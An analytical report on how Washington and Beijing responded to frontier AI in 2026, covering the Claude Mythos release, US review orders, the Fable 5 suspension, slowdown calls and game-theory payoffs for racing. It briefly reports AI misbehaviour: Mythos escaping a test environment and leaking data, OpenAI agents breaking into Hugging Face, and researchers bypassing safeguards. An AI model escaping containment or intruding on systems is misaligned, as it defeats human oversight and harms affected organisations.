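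One view is that Beijing mostly wants AI to make its factories, hospitals and offices more productive. That is the purpose of AI Plus, a national programme to spread AI through the economy, and Ding said at Davos that China was developing AI "mainly" for economic transition and better lives. Yang Jianlei (2026) sets out the theory in a Party journal article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"). He argues that AI is a new tool of production, and that people really want to develop an extension of human ability, not a second kind of mind. He thinks global competition is shifting from the size of models to their use in industry, where China has the advantage of a complete manufacturing base and plentiful electricity. He hopes China can escape the Western habit of simply piling up computing power. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*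 (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable.

Spending gives this view some support. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon said the same month that it expected to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. One might expect a country in an all-out race for general AI to spend more, but Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips even if they had the money.

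Other evidence suggests that China does want to compete at the frontier. Xi told the Politburo to win superiority, and Yang himself says that China must learn to lead after years of following. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* contrasts this with the American belief that China cares mainly about applications. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who thinks that many in the West underestimate China's progress on such work, partly because Chinese scientists describe it in different terms.

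Most of this second body of evidence concerns companies, whose ambitions may differ from the government's and whose roadmaps may be aimed at shareholders. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect general AI but not superintelligence. If officials share that expectation, they can want the world's best models without believing that the race could end in a decisive victory or an AI that nobody can stop.

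In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, is sure that there is a race. He describes China's policy as "development first, governance later" and writes that both governments see AI as a way to reshape the global order. He calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, but part of his description fits a stag hunt better, because he thinks both sides could recognise the benefits of cooperation and still fail to cooperate for lack of trust. He fears divided technical systems and slower growth, and says little about AI escaping control. He proposes a transactional dialogue in which each side uses its strengths to bargain.

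If the other view is right and Beijing is not trying to build general AI first, neither game describes its choices. Suppose a government sees no finish line and no risk of disaster. It values being ahead at the frontier at 65, joint restraint at 60 and being behind at 55, and it thinks the extra cost of racing is 20. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 45 and holding back is worth 60. If its rival races, racing is worth 40 and holding back is worth 55. This government therefore stays out of the race whatever its rival does. A government terrified of disaster would do the same, but this one does it to save money. It might readily sign a treaty limiting frontier AI, but it would not give up much to get one, since its rival's restraint is worth only 5 points to it.

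Washington could misread such a government by taking the data centres built for AI Plus as preparations for a sprint to superintelligence, or by taking a willingness to sign a deal as proof of shared fear. A deal to limit computing power could also fail because the chips that train frontier models can also run the AI in Chinese factories, a problem that neither game predicts.

China may be focusing on applications by choice or because it has to. Yang admits that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the high-end chips used for training, and a government that cannot win at the frontier has good reason to say that the frontier matters less. Seeing whether China kept this focus when it had plenty of chips would help test the two explanations, but American export controls are designed to keep it from getting them.

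## How governments reacted to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Until then, officials in Washington and Beijing had mostly discussed the dangers of AI in general terms. Now they had to decide how to respond to a particular model, and some of the options would mean giving something up.

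### What Mythos could do and who got it

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

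Although Anthropic was cautious about releasing Mythos, it also argued for fast development, telling governments in the April announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI.

Mythos had also shown a small loss of control. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, mentions that the model escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Governments then responded mostly to the threat of people using AI to hack.

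### From hands-off policy to voluntary review

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the White House might order several agencies to test new models. One of its sources said a related plan to test AI used by government was under way before Mythos, so Mythos does not explain the whole change. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described two of the options, a formal government review and a first look at each model without the power to block it. According to MacKenzie's *ARI applauds White House Move to Oversee AI*, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, previewed an order that could have gone further by requiring companies to get approval before release.

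Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The order was already voluntary, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Scheduling may also have contributed to the delay, since some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. But Trump himself explained the delay by citing the race with China. His remark, like Vance's answer to Douthat, does not show what he would have done if China had also been showing restraint.

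Twelve days later he signed a narrower order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, would use a classified test to decide which models were powerful enough. Trump specified that these provisions did not authorise compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, with securing the 30-day limit and keeping the scheme voluntary, while others pushed to make it mandatory. So at least some officials were willing to accept more delay than the president was.

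The classified test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its overseers but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, had listed evasion of human control among its three examples of danger. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled defences, including the powerful models themselves where appropriate. His officials evidently thought that Americans would be safer if defenders got these models quickly. That is a sensible response to hackers, but it is not a reason to build the models more slowly.

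### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, a version of the same new model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

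The government never explained the directive in detail, and there are at least three accounts of the motive:

- Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws.
- Goargula AI News (2026) relays a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm it, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised China in their discussions.
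- Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, places the order within a growing "showdown" between the company and the administration.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, adds that Anthropic released Fable without submitting it for the new voluntary testing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dates, because officials had until August to design the scheme. Anthropic also says that American and British government testers spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

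If the quarrel was the main motive, the ban is weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the model was. But officials were also cautious about OpenAI, which scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models after government requests, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026).

The ban had serious drawbacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology executives told the administration it had taken the best models away from defenders and "risked America's AI leadership". The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic pulled them, by Axios' count. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than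 99% of the time, and it had promised officials earlier access to future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He seems to have meant that the model should serve the United States, which is not how AI researchers use the word.

The directive's wording is better evidence of what officials feared than the shutdown it caused. They barred foreigners from using the model but not Americans, which makes sense if they feared hostile users. If they had feared losing control of the model itself, they would have had the same reason to bar Americans.

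### The unpublished rules

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and reviewed it with the leading companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the framework, but that the public would not see which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

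The American review arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes it as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and after June any company considering refusing a review knew what the government could do to it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for a fixed process to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic wanted a law allowing the government to block unsafe releases.

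The framework would be unusually good evidence of officials' fears if outsiders could read it, because officials had little reason to exaggerate in rules they did not plan to publish. The August meeting followed several incidents in which models "seemingly went rogue" (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Officials may have added tests for that behaviour, but the June order did not ask for any.

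### Beijing's warnings and countermeasures

The first Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos were mixed. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that the model initially met with scepticism and that state media later wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". ChinaTalk found that the Chinese technology press mostly believed Anthropic's claims but was more suspicious of its motives. One outlet imagined the company charging "protection money" to firms that shared its values.

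China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC had a more practical worry, that Chinese security firms would have to find and fix software flaws themselves while foreign competitors got help from Mythos. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws, but Chinese security firms had no access to the model or its findings. A slower race would ease this fear of being left behind only if Chinese firms caught up in the meantime.

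Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, took a different view. At an event in the US Capitol in late April, he argued that danger in any one country endangers all the others. He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. These are among the clearest calls for joint restraint by people close to the Chinese state, but neither man was announcing policy. The Economist also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, who thinks China's stated concerns are meant "to make the Americans look bad".

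What Chinese agencies actually did that summer was mainly aimed at American products:

- On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned against "relay services", the intermediaries through which Chinese developers reach American models such as Claude and GPT. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) lists its concerns as data leaks, breaches of privacy and unauthorised transfers of data abroad.
- On 8 July a platform run by the industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic described the mechanism as a measure against abuse, according to The News' *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).
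- By August officials were drafting sanctions and other penalties for American AI firms, for use if Washington moved first. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays a Bloomberg report, points out that such penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic, because it does not operate in China.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying its models by distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Anthropic's products starting 10 July, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (2026). In the same week, two US House committees were investigating American firms that build on Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*.

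Fear of Mythos could also have led officials to restrain Chinese developers, and in July it emerged that they were considering something similar. The Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). FDD describes simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains that regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it, and that they wanted powers like Washington's. Trivium also sees self-interest as a reason for caution, because if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, foreign hackers could use it against China.

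Adopting such limits would be a real sacrifice, but the ministry also discussed harsher penalties for stealing or leaking the technology, which suggests it wanted to protect trade secrets. Meanwhile, state-aligned cybersecurity firms were calling on Chinese developers to build an equivalent of Mythos. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, both powerful open models, apparently without close government scrutiny.

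### Britain and the European Union

America's allies mostly wanted to gain access to the new models and understand them. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the government bodies that tested Fable's safeguards. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Eleven days later, Washington cut off foreigners' access. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that governments and commentators abroad worried more about the precedent than about Fable. An ally that depends on American AI has reason to fear losing it suddenly, and may respond by building its own.

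### Which measures would slow a country's own AI

| Measure | Effect on the country's own developers | Effect on rivals' access |
|---|---|---|
| American review before release | Delays release by up to 30 days; training can continue | Gives trusted partners a head start |
| American ban on foreign users, June | Halted use of two models for 18 days | Cut off all foreigners |
| Chinese warnings about American tools | Deprive some programmers of good tools | None |
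| Chinese limits on foreign access (proposed) | Would cost foreign users and sales | Would keep the best models at home |

None of these measures stops anyone from training a more capable model. During an American review, a developer can keep using the model internally and start work on the next one. Even if all work stopped for the full 30 days, the delay would be short compared with the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected other companies to need to catch up. The part of the June directive most likely to slow development was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers, using the company's own model. Officials probably gave little thought to that effect.

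American vetting is still better evidence of fear than the Bletchley Declaration. Officials said attackers could use an American model against American systems, which could happen even while the United States led the race. They also accepted that releasing a model too hastily could make this harm worse. This was a change from a year earlier, when Krishnan and Sacks had described the race as a contest for customers.

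In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) separates the American worry that China will develop powerful AI from the worry that hacking tools will become available to everyone. The two tended to blur together after Mythos. Careful release helps with the spread of hacking tools, but the worry about China is a reason to go faster. In the top row of the worked example, a state facing a rival that races does 55 points better by racing than by holding back. If the state comes to believe that the winner could break into its power grid and banks at will, and so values losing at −150 instead of −50, the advantage of racing rises to 105. The values of racing alone and of joint restraint stay the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the state has a stronger reason not to be the only one that holds back.

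Trump seems to have had both worries. When asked that summer about tighter controls on AI companies, he said "we have to be careful in both ways", because he did not want restrictions to leave the United States second to China.

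## How Washington and Beijing answered the September 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and on the United States to seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed the same day. President Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded over the next ten days. Their answers come closer than any strategy document to showing whether the two governments would hold back.

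### What the developers proposed

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

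On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his post, which had 172 million views when Mok wrote. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

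Amodei published his essay four days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

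1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much as an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
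3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is safe, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his position, Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. He wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and credited the thought to Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary. He therefore shared the administration's fear of losing the race, but also feared losing control of AI. Someone with both fears can reasonably want to use a lead to improve safety. The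 chip-controls variant of the worked example showed that a government frightened enough of disaster may lose nothing by doing so, even if its rival keeps racing.

Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk endorsed the general idea. Their endorsement left the practical arrangements open, but Amodei's plan gave each government a fairly definite choice. Washington had to decide whether to help its companies slow down and whether to approach Beijing, and Beijing had to decide whether to join in.

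### Trump's replies, 12 to 22 September

Trump answered quickly and often.

- **12 September.** He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.
- **13 September.** Speaking to reporters, he played down the need for safety checks and suggested that he did not want to fall behind China, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.
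- **14 September.** In a series of social media posts, he called it a hoax that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, about which only China was happy.
- **22 September.** At the UN General Assembly he attacked AI oversight as a "globalist scheme", the phrase in Roytburg's headline.

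Guancha's *特朗普竟污蔑* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Washington Post, describes further posts by Trump from 14 September. He compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He claimed that people worried about AI only because America was so far ahead, and told them not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs.

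The first of the four questions to ask of any official statement is whether the speaker names a harm that would hit his own country even if it led the race. Trump denied the most obvious such harm, an AI takeover. His denial also implies a no to the second question, whether haste makes the harm more likely, since haste can't raise the risk of something that cannot happen.

Trump did not deny every danger. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) gives a fuller text, in which he boasts that his administration had stopped AI "people", including Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things. He also pointed to the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, which it had used against Anthropic in June. He evidently thought that the people who run AI companies needed watching, and his remark about a strong president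 makes sense only if AI needs some control. He seems to have thought the danger was smaller with himself in charge, much as Biden's officials had thought it was smaller in American hands.

With no risk of disaster, the worked example is a prisoner's dilemma if each side expects to win a joint race half the time. A government that fears no disaster but puts its chance of winning above about 73% prefers a joint race to joint restraint, and is then in deadlock. Trump sounded much more confident than even odds: "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The posts fit either game, but their boasts about the American lead point towards deadlock.

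Trump did not answer the third question, what he would do if China also slowed down. When he claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, he assumed an answer to the fourth, that China would carry on. China would gain if America alone held back. In the top row of the worked example, a country goes from −7.5 to 80 if its rival drops out of the race. But Trump left out the case where both hold back, in which each goes from −7.5 to 60.

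The omission is more defensible than it looks, because Amodei's first two steps would slow only companies in democratic countries. China would be free to continue until governments reached the third step, and Trump could reasonably doubt that they ever would. But he did not address Amodei's condition that American companies slow down by no more than their lead. That condition would not matter to someone who sees no danger, because they would see no use for the extra time.

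David Sacks argued that Amodei and Altman could control the pace themselves without new regulation, according to Scribner. Yoshua Bengio made a similar point to the Security Council, but Sacks used it to argue that the government need not act. Sacks's point is a partly fair criticism of any executive who complains of a race while taking part in it. It doesn't help a company that would slow down only if its competitors did, especially if the law makes it risky for them to agree to do so.

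Trump's meeting with the heads of the big AI companies at the White House two weeks later, on 29 September, gave some indication of how literally to take his posts. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms he offered them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That day Trump and six companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes supervision by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that the accord encourages industry-wide steps like the outside evaluators he had proposed.

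"Hoax" probably exaggerated the president's view, or at least his government's, since he would have had little reason to endorse audits if he thought the whole subject was a fraud. He was consistent on speed, however, since the accord sets no limit on it and he told the companies to press ahead.

### Two replies from the Chinese Foreign Ministry

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, gave two answers that seem to conflict. On 14 September he appeared to dismiss the American warnings, and the next day he called for prompt safeguards against AI getting out of control. Both statements are in the ministry's transcripts.

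The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) records Guo calling for open and inclusive development of AI. He then said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance and were in no one's interest. Scribner presents these remarks as criticism of the calls to slow down, and many readers took them that way.

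That reading is doubtful because the Reuters correspondent had asked Guo about both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the claim that China must not get ahead much better than they fit a proposal to go slower. Guo may have meant to dismiss the fear of AI, the fear of China or both, but he did not say which.

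Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify. In its reply, recorded in *Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), the ministry dropped the complaint about fear-mongering. It said that because AI is developing at "an incredible speed", it is all the more important to govern it well and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". It added that China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and cited version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the same day Guo spoke of fear-mongering.

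Xi's Shanghai speech in July had left it unclear whether he meant to connect the speed of AI with loss of control. The ministry connected the two in one sentence, giving fast progress as a reason to worry more about control. This comes close to answering the question about haste, but the ministry's remedy is to speed up the safeguards, and it does not propose slowing AI.

In its reply, the ministry also appears to answer Amodei's plan. In the Chinese text, which Guancha prints at length, it says that individual countries or companies can hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. That position would rule out a pace set by American companies and their allies, which China would then have to accept or reject, but would still allow a slowdown agreed with China.

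The two replies are compatible, because a government can fear loss of control, resent being described as the danger, and want the rules made somewhere it has a vote. Guo did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did, or whether he believed they would. Those omissions are more important than what he said for identifying which game the governments are playing. Bloomberg had also asked about biological weapons, and he answered with a general promise to prevent misuse.

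Much of the wording of the 15 September reply, including the phrase about inherent and secondary risks, comes from Xi's speech, so the reply should not be treated as a new decision. A spokesman asked to clarify something awkward will usually repeat language that his leader has already approved. The weekend before the reply, as Amodei was asking for restraint, Xi announced a plan to spread AI faster. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an initiative on open-source AI and promised that China would help set up an open-source community for the group.

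### A slowdown that freezes the lead

A Chinese official had ample reason to suspect the Americans of trying to lock in their advantage, though Guo did not accuse them of it. Amodei offered to slow down only as far as American companies could without losing first place, and he promised that a coordinated pace would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". In November he restated his third step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". In May his company, Anthropic, had argued in *2028* (2026) that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and that they had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition.

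Beijing could see these proposals as a request that China stop while in second place and stay there without the best chips. Pakistan's foreign minister raised a similar worry at the Security Council later that month.

The suspicion changes the payoffs even for a government that fears disaster. The worked example assumed that joint restraint was worth 60 to each side, as it might be if the two were level. Suppose instead that restraint makes the current ranking permanent, and that the follower values a safe second place at only 10.

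| What the follower believes about disaster | Racing alone | Joint restraint | Joint race | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | 20 | 10 | −72.5 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% if one races, 10% if both do | 80 | 10 | −7.5 | −62.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No risk | 100 | 10 | 25 | −50 | Deadlock |

The beliefs in the top row produced a stag hunt when restraint was worth 60. If the slowdown freezes the leader's lead, the follower fears losing control just as much but is now tempted to cheat. That fear would not bring it into such a slowdown without strict inspection, and a follower with no such fear would refuse outright.

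Smith argued on 14 September that China needed to become "properly scared" of AI. Judging by the table, this would help because it could move China out of deadlock, but the terms on offer matter too.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, also objects that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would first run the risk of misalignment, and might dominate democracies militarily only if they avoided it. Bauschard's stronger point is that people in San Francisco may see an overwhelming American lead as a margin of safety, but Beijing could see it as a reason to act, for example against Taiwan, before the lead becomes permanent.

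Trump said openly that a slowdown would please only China. The evidence that China believes a slowdown would benefit America is weaker, because that belief is inferred from what the Americans proposed and from China's complaints about American technology policy. If both governments do hold these beliefs, they need not contradict each other, because each is reasonable for the kind of slowdown that government has in mind. Trump was imagining that America stops and China continues, which would help China catch up, while a Chinese sceptic imagines that everyone stops where they are, which would preserve America's lead.

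The two governments' concerns are also hard to satisfy together. Inspections could reassure Washington that China had really slowed down, but they would not narrow China's gap with the United States. Letting China catch up first, or selling it more chips, might reassure Beijing, but Trump would see it as proof that he had been right.

### The election, the markets and the summit

Trump had several reasons to say what he did whether or not he believed it. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and he put AI and data centres together in his complaint about a conspiracy. Data centres are a local political issue, unlike runaway AI, because people live near them and pay electricity bills. He had championed their construction, so it would have been hard for him to agree that the AI running in them might be dangerous. But many people had just read Coxon's warning, and telling worried voters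 that they had fallen for a hoax was not an obvious way to win them over. The campaign may have made him more combative without determining which side he took.

Trump may well have had the simpler motive of calming investors. Amodei published on a Saturday, and Trump wrote his longest replies on Monday morning, around the time American markets reopened. His posts about bankruptcy and the golden goose are about money. Any president who depended on the AI boom for economic growth would have had the same incentive, even if privately alarmed. The timing is weak evidence at most, because Trump had already begun to dismiss the warnings on Saturday.

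Both governments were also preparing for a summit. On 14 September the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda because of worries about catastrophe. On 21 September China announced Xi's state visit to the United States, and Guo spoke of strengthening dialogue and properly managing differences, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). The two presidents met on 24 September. With bargaining about to begin, Trump had reason to sound as if he needed nothing, and his claim that a slowdown would be a gift to China would have helped him demand more in return for any concession. Guo had reason to be polite, and in his answers on AI he criticised no American official by name, although Trump had just brought China into an argument with American companies.

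Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" came at the United Nations, two days before he received Xi. A president can detest global oversight and still make a deal with one rival, so the remark is much weaker evidence against a bilateral slowdown than against the UN channel that China preferred.

These motives make the tone of the September statements poor evidence of what either government believed. They do less to explain why neither government answered the calls by publicly offering to slow down if the other did and could prove it. Such an offer commits a government to nothing until its rival accepts, and any state that wants its rival to hold back could gain by making it. The summit days later also made it a good time for an offer. A government in a stag hunt would have had the most reason to make one, and a government in deadlock would have had the most reason to avoid it, in case the other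 side accepted. Trump and Guo may have stayed silent because they feared looking weak, or because they wanted to keep the subject for a private meeting.

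## What the United States and China agreed about AI, 2024 to 2026

Trump and Xi had three chances to discuss a slowdown privately in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments had first talked about AI under Biden, and the results of those talks are a useful standard for judging the later ones.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to start them. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology and did not expect concrete results. The talks produced none, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and pressure. Neither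 government reported any discussion of the harm a country might do to itself by building frontier models too fast. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi got further on nuclear weapons. After they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments' readouts said the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use these weapons, so neither side can say the other overstated what was agreed. The commitment was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made it in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

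By agreeing to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two presidents acknowledged one way in which AI could ruin the country using it. A launch system that misread a radar signal could start a nuclear war no matter which country had the better AI. But neither government had said it wanted to remove people from that decision, and a state could fully keep the promise while training frontier models as fast as its chips allowed. The danger doesn't require a frontier model, since a fairly simple program connected to a missile could cause it.

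### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Mythos shifted discussion of AI risk from "feel-good governance language" to actual weaknesses in computer networks. She says Chinese officials were sceptical at first but came to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telecoms and logistics exposed.

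Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol covering misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. Two countries can cooperate on all three while racing each other. She also expects Beijing to push ahead with AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap past its rivals.

Paul Triolo, of the same institute, says Mythos made both governments more concerned about several risks, including loss of control. He suggests that the United States at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. The United States would give up much more by doing this than by agreeing to a protocol, because it would be sharing part of what makes its lead valuable.

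The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Officials may have discussed AI without announcing anything, but governments publish such fact sheets to advertise success, so there was probably little progress on AI to report. A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

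The visit took place amid distrust. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, a complaint about the United States losing its lead.

### Washington, September 2026

A few days before Xi's state visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

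The ministry presumably meant the first dialogue under Trump, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. Diplomats and national security staff had gone to Geneva, whereas Bessent and He, who run their countries' trade negotiations, were in charge of the new dialogue. Having trade negotiators in charge made it easier to bargain over AI along with tariffs and chips, and also easier for AI to become one more item on a list of results.

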